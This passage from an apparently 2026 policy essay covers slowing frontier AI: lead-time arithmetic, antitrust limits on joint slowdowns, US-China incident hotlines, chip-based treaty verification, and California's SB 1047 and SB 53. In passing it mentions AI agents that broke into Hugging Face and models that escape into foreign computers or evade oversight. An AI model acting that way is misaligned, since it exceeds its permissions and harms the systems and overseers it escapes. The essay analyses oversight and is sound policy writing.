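The long periods in the table make gentle pacing look better than it is. A leader that runs at three-quarters speed for 24 months gives up six months' progress, the same as if it had stopped completely for six months. If the leader and its rival would otherwise progress at the same rate, the leader can delay its own progress by only L months before the rival catches up, whatever speed it chooses. It can decide when to use those months, and they will probably be most useful when its models are most dangerous.

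This is a problem for Amodei's plan. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A single company could therefore delay by only a few months without losing its lead. All the American companies together could delay by six to twelve months, which at most reaches the low end of the "year or two" that Amodei wants. To get two years, the United States would have to slow China down, reach an agreement with it, or accept losing the lead.

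Amodei wants tighter controls on exports to China, which could help with the first of these. If they reduced China's pace to a fraction g of what it would have been, the lead would last

L / (g − f) months

With g = 0.9 and f = 0.75, a six-month lead would last 40 months instead of 24, and the leader could delay its progress by ten months instead of six. This assumes the controls work from the first day and that China does not find a way around them.

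The calculation also assumes that both sides work at a constant pace and that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If the rival stole the leader's newest model, the lead would disappear immediately. A rival could also train its own model on the leader's published answers. If that gained it two months, a six-month lead would shrink to four months, which would last 16 months if the leader worked at three-quarters speed.

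Copying can also have the opposite effect, because a rival that depends on the leader's work has less to copy when the leader slows down. If half of the rival's progress comes from copying, and that half slows along with the leader, then a leader that slows to 75 percent of its original speed slows the rival to 87.5 percent, and a six-month lead lasts 48 months. Any pacing plan should therefore include better protection against theft and a slower release of results.

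Unreleased models make the true lead hard to measure. Suppose the leader appears six months ahead based on public models, but the rival has an unreleased model four months better than its public one. If the leader has no unreleased model of its own, its true lead is only two months, and if it slows to three-quarters speed, that lead lasts eight months instead of 24. Comparing public models can also underestimate a lead. Anthropic's may look smaller than it is now that the company has paused general releases.

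Recursive self-improvement would make it especially unrealistic to assume a constant pace. If the rival began using AI to work twice as fast while the leader continued at three-quarters of the old pace, a six-month lead would be gone in less than five months. A government that slows its own companies therefore needs to know how fast their rivals are improving and to decide in advance how it will respond if the rivals speed up.

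### The objection about China

In September, President Trump made the simplest case against slowing down when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. If the winner gained lasting military or economic dominance, even a small lead would be worth keeping. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban in one country, since any lead will eventually run out. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on those agreements.

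Supporters of a slowdown reply that a country gains nothing by building a superintelligence it cannot control. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how likely loss of control is. Someone who thinks it very unlikely may reasonably worry more about a Chinese lead, while someone who agrees with MIRI should not want either country to build superintelligence first.

Mowshowitz (2026) defends a middle position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He and Amodei argue that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The calculation above supports this for a delay of a few months, but not for a delay of several years unless China also slows down.

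### What people would lose by waiting

A slowdown could also delay cures people badly need. Amodei, who wants to slow down anyway, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Cancer alone kills nearly 10 million people a year, so a slowdown that postponed a cure by six months could cause almost 5 million additional deaths.

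That is an enormous cost, but reducing the risk of extinction could save even more people. With about 8 billion people alive, a delay that cost 5 million lives would break even, in expected lives, if it reduced the chance of extinction by

5 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.06 percentage points

The comparison leaves out every other disease and everyone not yet born. It also assumes that a slowdown at the frontier would delay a cure by the same amount, although clinical trials account for much of the wait for a new drug, and researchers could keep using existing models. Nobody can measure a change of 0.06 percentage points in the risk of extinction. But the result does show that a person need not consider extinction likely to accept a later cure, provided the delay makes AI safer. If companies did not use the extra time for safety, more people would die of the disease and the risk of extinction would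 not fall.

Some AI enthusiasts think that a slower start could bring the benefits sooner. Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could interrupt development for much longer than any pacing plan would. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators authorized no new nuclear reactors until 2012, although utilities were already canceling reactors before the accident. But enthusiasts who don't expect such an accident have little reason to accept a guaranteed delay to avoid one.

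### Antitrust law and the companies' motives

Any company can legally slow down on its own, but competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and people who prove that such an agreement harmed them can collect three times their losses. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled that year without admitting to the alleged conspiracy.

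Good intentions may not be a sufficient antitrust defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the dangers of competition itself could not justify restricting it. AI companies would probably do better to defend a specific joint safety measure than to argue that competition in AI is too dangerous.

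A lawsuit has already accused four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could leave paying subscribers with worse products. ABC15 reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), nine days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. The plaintiffs would have to prove an actual agreement. The chief executives publicly endorsed a slower pace within hours of one another, but competitors can make similar statements without having agreed to slow down.

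AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" here means trying to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity in seeking both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The subtitle of Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request "a ruse".

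The two requests are consistent, since a company that wants a law might also want permission to coordinate until the law passes. But a broad exemption could protect agreements on prices or hiring that have nothing to do with safety. It may also be unnecessary. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can legally do more safety work together than the debate suggests. For example, they may jointly ask Congress for a law, and they can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. Lawyers still disagree about how much coordination the law allows. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a joint slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

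The simplest solution is for the government to impose the same limit on each company separately. The companies then don't need to agree on anything, and an agency decides how long each waiting period lasts. Amodei's proposed legislation would work this way, which weakens the case for a broad exemption.

It does not remove the suspicion that the companies want a slowdown for their own benefit. If everyone slows down proportionally, the leaders stay ahead and spend less on racing one another. Investors do not seem to have minded Anthropic's first steps. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced them, though share prices also move for other reasons. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and says that none had taken meaningful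 steps to keep that promise by early September. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, but it said that no incident had caused the delay, and it can end its other measures at any time.

Whether a rule shields the leading companies from competition depends on which companies it binds. An industry-wide agreement to slow down would protect the leaders if it also bound smaller companies trying to catch up. A legal limit that applied only at the frontier would reduce their lead, because everyone behind them could continue at full speed. The leaders' support for such a limit would therefore be better evidence of sincerity than their support for an exemption. But as the smaller companies caught up, more of them would be able to build dangerous models, and the limit would have to apply to each company that reached the frontier.

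## Making and checking agreements between countries

A country that slows its own AI companies for more than a few months risks losing its lead to a country that doesn't. Governments that want a longer slowdown therefore need an agreement, above all between the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Each government would want proof that the other was keeping its promises, which may mean letting foreign inspectors into buildings that both countries now guard closely.

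### What countries could agree on

A hotline for AI incidents is the easiest thing for two governments to agree on, because neither has to give up a system or admit an inspector. Each promises to warn the other if, for example, a model escapes into foreign computers.

Governments could also ban a few uses that all of them fear. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. But neither side can check that the other is keeping the promise without seeing inside its nuclear command system.

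Testing each other's models before release would be harder, since foreign testers might learn how to copy a model or attack it. Some friendly countries already run joint tests through an international network founded in November 2024, which includes the American and British institutes but not China.

An agreement to limit recursive self-improvement would be hard to make and check because it would apply to research inside companies, where they keep their most valuable secrets. An agreement to prohibit superintelligence would be even harder because both governments would have to give up something that each fears the other will get first, and one successful violation could defeat the agreement.

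A ban on very large training runs would be harder to negotiate than some other agreements, but it could be easier to check, because such runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can look for both.

### How the summits changed their subject

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration mentions unintended problems of control. The signatories resolved to identify shared risks, support research and develop their own policies, but they did not promise to restrict any model. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help to test new models before release.

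The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to setting a limit. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, this time without China, planned to propose thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and wanted the proposals ready for the following summit, in France. Their examples included models that evade human oversight or copy themselves. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds. But each company would set its own thresholds, and no government committed to enforcing the promise.

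Governments meeting in Paris in February 2025 did not adopt any such thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement that was mostly about access to AI, jobs and energy use. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, but it objected that the statement was too vague about global governance and included too little about national security.

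More than 80 countries and international organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and left security largely to voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

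Over these four meetings, the number of signatories nearly tripled while the promises about dangerous models shrank. The hosts were partly responsible, since France and India wanted investment and wider access to AI. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 mattered at least as much. A long list of signatures therefore does not necessarily mean progress toward limits on frontier models.

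### Red lines and the United Nations

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, released the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the opening week of the United Nations General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement strongly. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but they left the choice of red lines to governments. That made the call easier to sign but postponed the hardest part of the work. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments are nowhere near an enforceable global agreement on red lines.

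The UN has so far created bodies to study and discuss AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose yearly report is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. It also set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect companies, issue binding rules, or address military AI. Even so, the United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, while 117 countries voted for it.

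The Security Council can make decisions that bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto them. In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature the only treaty specifically about AI. Countries that join must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but the treaty exempts national defense and does not limit how capable a model may be.

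### The American-Chinese hotline

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than at the UN. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Two months later, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials said safety talks would give the United States insight into China's advances and weaknesses, which is a selfish reason for Washington to take part. China can learn about the United States in the same way.

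On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the proposal left out export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials who negotiate tariffs were therefore also handling AI incidents, which gave the subject a regular place on the agenda but tied it to the state of trade relations.

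Trump and Xi accepted the idea in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the Americans called the technology "SI" and the Chinese called it AI. The two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. Neither text defines an incident, obliges a government to report one, or limits what either country may build. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

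A hotline could still prevent a serious mistake. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick, believable warning could stop them from retaliating. But the government giving the warning would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a model, and would reveal something about what that model can do.

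Officials also have to answer when their counterparts call. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular drills would help build that habit. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi also agreed in September to have their militaries sign a memorandum on crisis communications. An AI incident that looked like an attack would probably involve those military channels too.

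The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the trip, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods is much easier than exchanging models, because neither side has to show the other an unreleased system.

Afterward, Bessent announced an understanding about military AI but described it in two different ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first description would bar a drone from choosing even a single target alone, while the second would allow it if a person had approved the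 operation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for coordination on security risks and for AI that always remains under human control. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and a joint written text would settle which description is right.

### Counting chips

Any agreement stricter than a hotline needs verification, a way for one country to check that another is following the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the fullest survey of the options. It would have inspectors track AI chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors can follow the chips from the factory. Training runs are harder to find because a developer can spread one over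 many ordinary-looking sites.

A rough calculation shows how few chips a violation would take. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that in training. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in both the EU's AI Act and the Sanders-Casar bill, would therefore need

10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

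With 5,000 chips, that takes 58 days. Newer chips are faster, so a violator would need fewer of them.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Available in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at factories and data centers | Missing or undeclared chips at the places inspectors visit | Chips that someone hid before the first count | Yes, if countries grant access |
| Location signals from chips | Chips that have left their declared region | Older chips, and chips whose secret key someone has stolen | Commercial versions only |
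| On-site inspectors and cameras | Added, removed or rewired chips | What the chips are computing | Yes, if countries grant access |
| Power, heat and network monitoring | Heavy use, and the data traffic typical of large training runs | Training disguised as permitted work | Sensors yes, reliable interpretation no |
| Repeating a sample of the declared work | False records | Work that nobody recorded | No |
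| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Yes, but no international program for AI exists |

The first count of chips would be the weakest point. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000, enough for 28 groups of 5,000. China is also building its own chip industry, and Bessent says it has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy. Nvidia's sales records would therefore miss a growing share of China's chips, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

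Chips could also report where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay t. Because no signal travels faster than light (speed c), the distance to the chip is at most

c × t / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. A cheater can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can make it seem closer only by stealing its key and having another computer answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart consider such key theft the main security problem.

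Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to estimate a chip's location. It is much harder to design a version that withstands tampering by a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. Trust is also a problem. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features in a chip it sold to China, though Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door. Officials who see a location signal as a foreign spying device will not readily accept one as a treaty requirement unless their own engineers help design it.

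### Looking inside data centers

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. A declared data center with 100,000 H100s would provide 876 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden training run of 10^25 FLOP would use less than 1 percent of that. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the center's work. If the treaty set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.9 percent.

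One way to do this is for the operator to keep a record of every job and for inspectors to rerun a sample of the jobs to check that they get the same results. They would have to do this in a computing center that both countries trusted not to leak code or models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Inspectors could also watch a building's electricity use, heat and network traffic without reading any code. They would then be able to tell if supposedly idle chips were running. But a well-funded government could disguise training, so Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would expose it.

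They find it more promising to limit the connections between chips. Training one large model requires chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot sends out only a little text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with one another but allow them only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. That group could still run a finished model, but could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a training run. This requires physical access and only modest changes to existing equipment.

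The same limit would do little against recursive self-improvement. An AI system that does research is a finished model producing text and code, so thousands of copies could keep looking for better training methods despite narrow connections. Experiments would still need training compute, but small ones might fit inside a group of 128 chips. Checking a limit on AI-run research would require monitoring how companies use their finished models. Scher and Thiergart consider that difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy.

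Another option is to attach a secure processor to each chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Its case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require continuous on-site monitoring at declared groups of chips. Its restrictions would start at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the treaty's technical body decided that it could not reliably check some chips, their owner would have to switch them off. This puts the burden of proof on the owner and keeps gaps in the technology from letting violations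 through. The rule would be severe for a hospital or university with a small cluster.

People can reveal what instruments miss. A secret run needs engineers, and one of them could report it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues recommend several largely independent layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblower programs. If six checks were fully independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed is

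1 − 0.5^6 ≈ 98 percent

The true figure would be lower, because a government that can tamper with sensors can probably also threaten its engineers. A treaty could protect whistleblowers by letting inspectors interview staff in private and by offering asylum to those who report a violation.

In shared testing of models, a country could hand over a less dangerous model than the one it uses. Some existing chips can run a test in a sealed area of memory and confirm that the model being tested is the one the country declared, without revealing the model to the testers. Scher and Thiergart warn that these chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government.

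They conclude that countries could verify many agreements even at short notice, although most of the methods first need years of research. Physical access can often replace missing technology, so an agreement signed soon would need to let more foreign inspectors into more buildings. A less intrusive agreement would have to wait for better equipment. Governments could pay for the research now without agreeing on any limit.

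### How far the nuclear comparison holds

People who want an international AI agency often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Countries that have pledged not to acquire nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. They check whether a "significant quantity" is missing, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. Advanced chips, like plutonium, are physical, expensive and hard to make, so the same method of declaring, counting and sealing would suit them well.

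After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program while its declared material passed inspection. In response, the agency introduced an additional agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors visit more places and test the environment for traces of nuclear work. Secret AI training leaves no traces in soil or water, so an AI agency would depend more on chip records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

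Other differences make AI harder to control than nuclear material. A compute limit would have to keep falling as training methods improve, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changes. Checking an inventory can reveal stolen nuclear material but not a copied model, because the original stays in place. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fits on a 2-terabyte drive. Businesses everywhere also use the same chips that could train a dangerous model, while most people never need enriched uranium.

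The IAEA is also a poor model for restraining the strongest countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to keep nuclear weapons, and inspections of their civilian sites are voluntary. An AI agreement would have to bind the two leading AI countries first. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer match because it subjected two rivals to intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's country for 13 years. However, both countries still had other nuclear weapons, and missiles are easier for inspectors to see than training runs.

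Detecting a violation doesn't end it. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after years of accusing Russia of breaking it. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A country caught training a forbidden model might need only weeks to finish it. An AI treaty would need penalties that its members had agreed on in advance, because the United States and China can veto Security Council action against them.

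### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, he had already been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), he has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Someone who doubts the danger has little reason to accept inspectors. Even people who take it seriously may worry that a global regulator would be slow, or that rival governments would use it to hold back American companies. But Trump accepted a hotline and, by Bessent's account, a promise about military AI. His administration would therefore be more likely to sign a narrow deal between two countries than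 one creating a world agency.

Many Americans also believe that China would sign an agreement and ignore it. They can point to September 2015, when Xi and President Barack Obama each promised that his government would not use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. In an older and worse case, the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspections, and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

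These cases are good reasons to refuse an agreement that nobody can check, but weaker reasons to refuse one with inspections, which is designed for countries that don't trust each other. Inspectors would need to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond. A country with a longer lead could find out later and still have time.

Amodei, who wants both export controls on China and coordination with it on safety, welcomed the hotline in November. The two aims partly support each other, since controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, and Scher and Thiergart note that fewer governments would then have to take part in monitoring. But controls also push China to build a separate chip industry, which would be harder for foreign inspectors to monitor. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those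 Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Chinese officials say they want cooperation on AI safety. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 called for AI to stay under human control and opposed using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply of AI technology. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. After the September summit, China called the dialogue with Washington an important pathway for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

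A commentary from the state-run site China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of AI worldwide"), gives the Chinese case at more length. It warns of false information, loss of privacy, discrimination and malicious use, and calls on the two countries to assess risks together and prepare for emergencies. It also argues that technological and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation and limit cooperation. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

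Critics can read these statements as an attempt to get chips in exchange for talk, and they include no offer to let inspectors into a Chinese data center. But Washington has not made a concrete offer of mutual inspection either. Chinese leaders also have reasons to distrust the United States. In 2018, Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what would stop a later president from abandoning an AI agreement after China had opened its data centers to inspectors.

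## Getting a proposal adopted

Most proposals about AI have no treaty behind them, and even a treaty restrains companies only once governments have turned it into domestic rules. In the United States, a bill usually has to get through a committee, pass both chambers, and then be signed by the president or a state governor. Because opponents can block it at any of these steps, supporters often keep a bill alive by removing provisions that particular opponents dislike. The final law may therefore do much less than the first draft.

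Two bills by State Senator Scott Wiener have gone through the whole process in California under the same governor. SB 1047 failed in 2024, and SB 53 became law a year later. Comparing them is about as close as AI policy gets to an experiment, although more than the text changed.

### SB 1047 and its opponents

At its first hearings, Wiener's bill covered developers of powerful models and companies that rent out the computing power to train them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It would also have set up a public computing cluster and a state body to oversee developers.

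By the time the legislature passed it in August 2024, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft, and have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" (Digital Trends, *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model if the risk was unreasonable.

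The Center for AI Safety's political arm and two other advocacy groups sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it in a press release from Wiener's office and asked for "legislation with real teeth". Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also supported it.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, answered that he would also prefer federal regulation but doubted Congress would act, and Congress still has not acted more than two years later.

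Critics also feared that the shutdown duty would put an end to models whose weights anyone can download, because no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener limited the duty to copies the developer controls. That removed the threat to open models, but it also meant that the duty didn't cover copies of a dangerous model that people had downloaded.

### How the bill changed before the veto

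Not all of the amendments weakened the bill. An analysis for a California Assembly committee recommended ending an exemption for some models, letting state officials update the definition of a covered model from 2027, and requiring outside audits from 2028. The final text moved the first audits up to 2026.

In August, Wiener made larger concessions. He dropped the new state agency and the threat of perjury charges for false statements to it. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had prevented it. The attorney general could seek the largest penalties only after a violation had caused harm or created an imminent danger.

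Some of these changes responded to a letter from Anthropic, which had said it could not support the bill without amendments. But Wiener told KQED that he made them largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom, because the state had a huge budget deficit. A new agency costs money whether or not companies object to it, so the amendments reflect budget pressure as well as the industry's influence. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it, while Microsoft stayed neutral.

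Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Crouse (2024) reported in *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* that his office wrote that the bill "falls short of providing a flexible, comprehensive solution" to catastrophic risks. His main argument, quoted in The Hill, was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

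Newsom complained that the bill covered too little, and he was right that small models can be dangerous. But covering them would have extended the bill to many more companies, including the start-ups that opponents said they wanted to protect. Less than two weeks before the veto, he told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on the industry, especially on open-source developers. That remark is better evidence of what troubled him than his complaint about the bill's coverage.

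His decision was effectively final. An override would have required votes from 54 of the Assembly's 80 members, and fewer than 50 had voted for the bill. California's legislature had not overridden a veto in more than 40 years.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Li and other experts to help the state work out rules for frontier models. He later chose her to lead a report with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those disclosures, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also advised against relying on training compute alone to decide which companies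 the rules should cover.

Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties require over $500 million in revenue |
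| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Kept, as a published framework |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped; large developers disclose any use of outside evaluators |
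| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Kept, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Duties on companies renting out computing power | Identify large customers and be able to cut them off | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers | Protected, including contractors | Kept, for employees responsible for safety |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Kept |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

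Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have faced a fine of $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. But the attorney general could have sought that fine only if the violation caused harm or an imminent danger. SB 53's smaller fine is a weaker penalty for a disaster, but it is easier to impose before one happens because it also applies when a company fails to publish a required document.

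SB 53 still leaves out small models, the fault Newsom had named in his message vetoing SB 1047. It uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue test leaves even fewer companies with the main duties. His stated objection therefore cannot explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. He probably signed SB 53 because it requires much less of companies and because experts he had chosen, including an opponent of SB 1047, had recommended the general approach.

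The experts' report explains only part of the result. The experts had favored outside verification, and Wiener's July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but he removed the requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, so Newsom could sign it without facing united opposition from the industry.

### Three other rules that shrank, slipped or disappeared

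President Joe Biden bypassed Congress in October 2023 by signing an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order took effect quickly. But Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal it, and President Donald Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reporting routine but had not finished it. Repealing a regulation usually takes months of public procedure, whereas a president can cancel an executive order immediately.

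New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on it until December. New York governors often sign a bill after legislative leaders promise to amend it in the next session, which lets a governor rewrite a bill without vetoing it. Hochul used this practice to bring the act close to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, replaced a test based on training costs with a revenue threshold, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act kept a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents. Once California had a law, companies could argue against any stricter provision in the New York bill by asking the state to match California.

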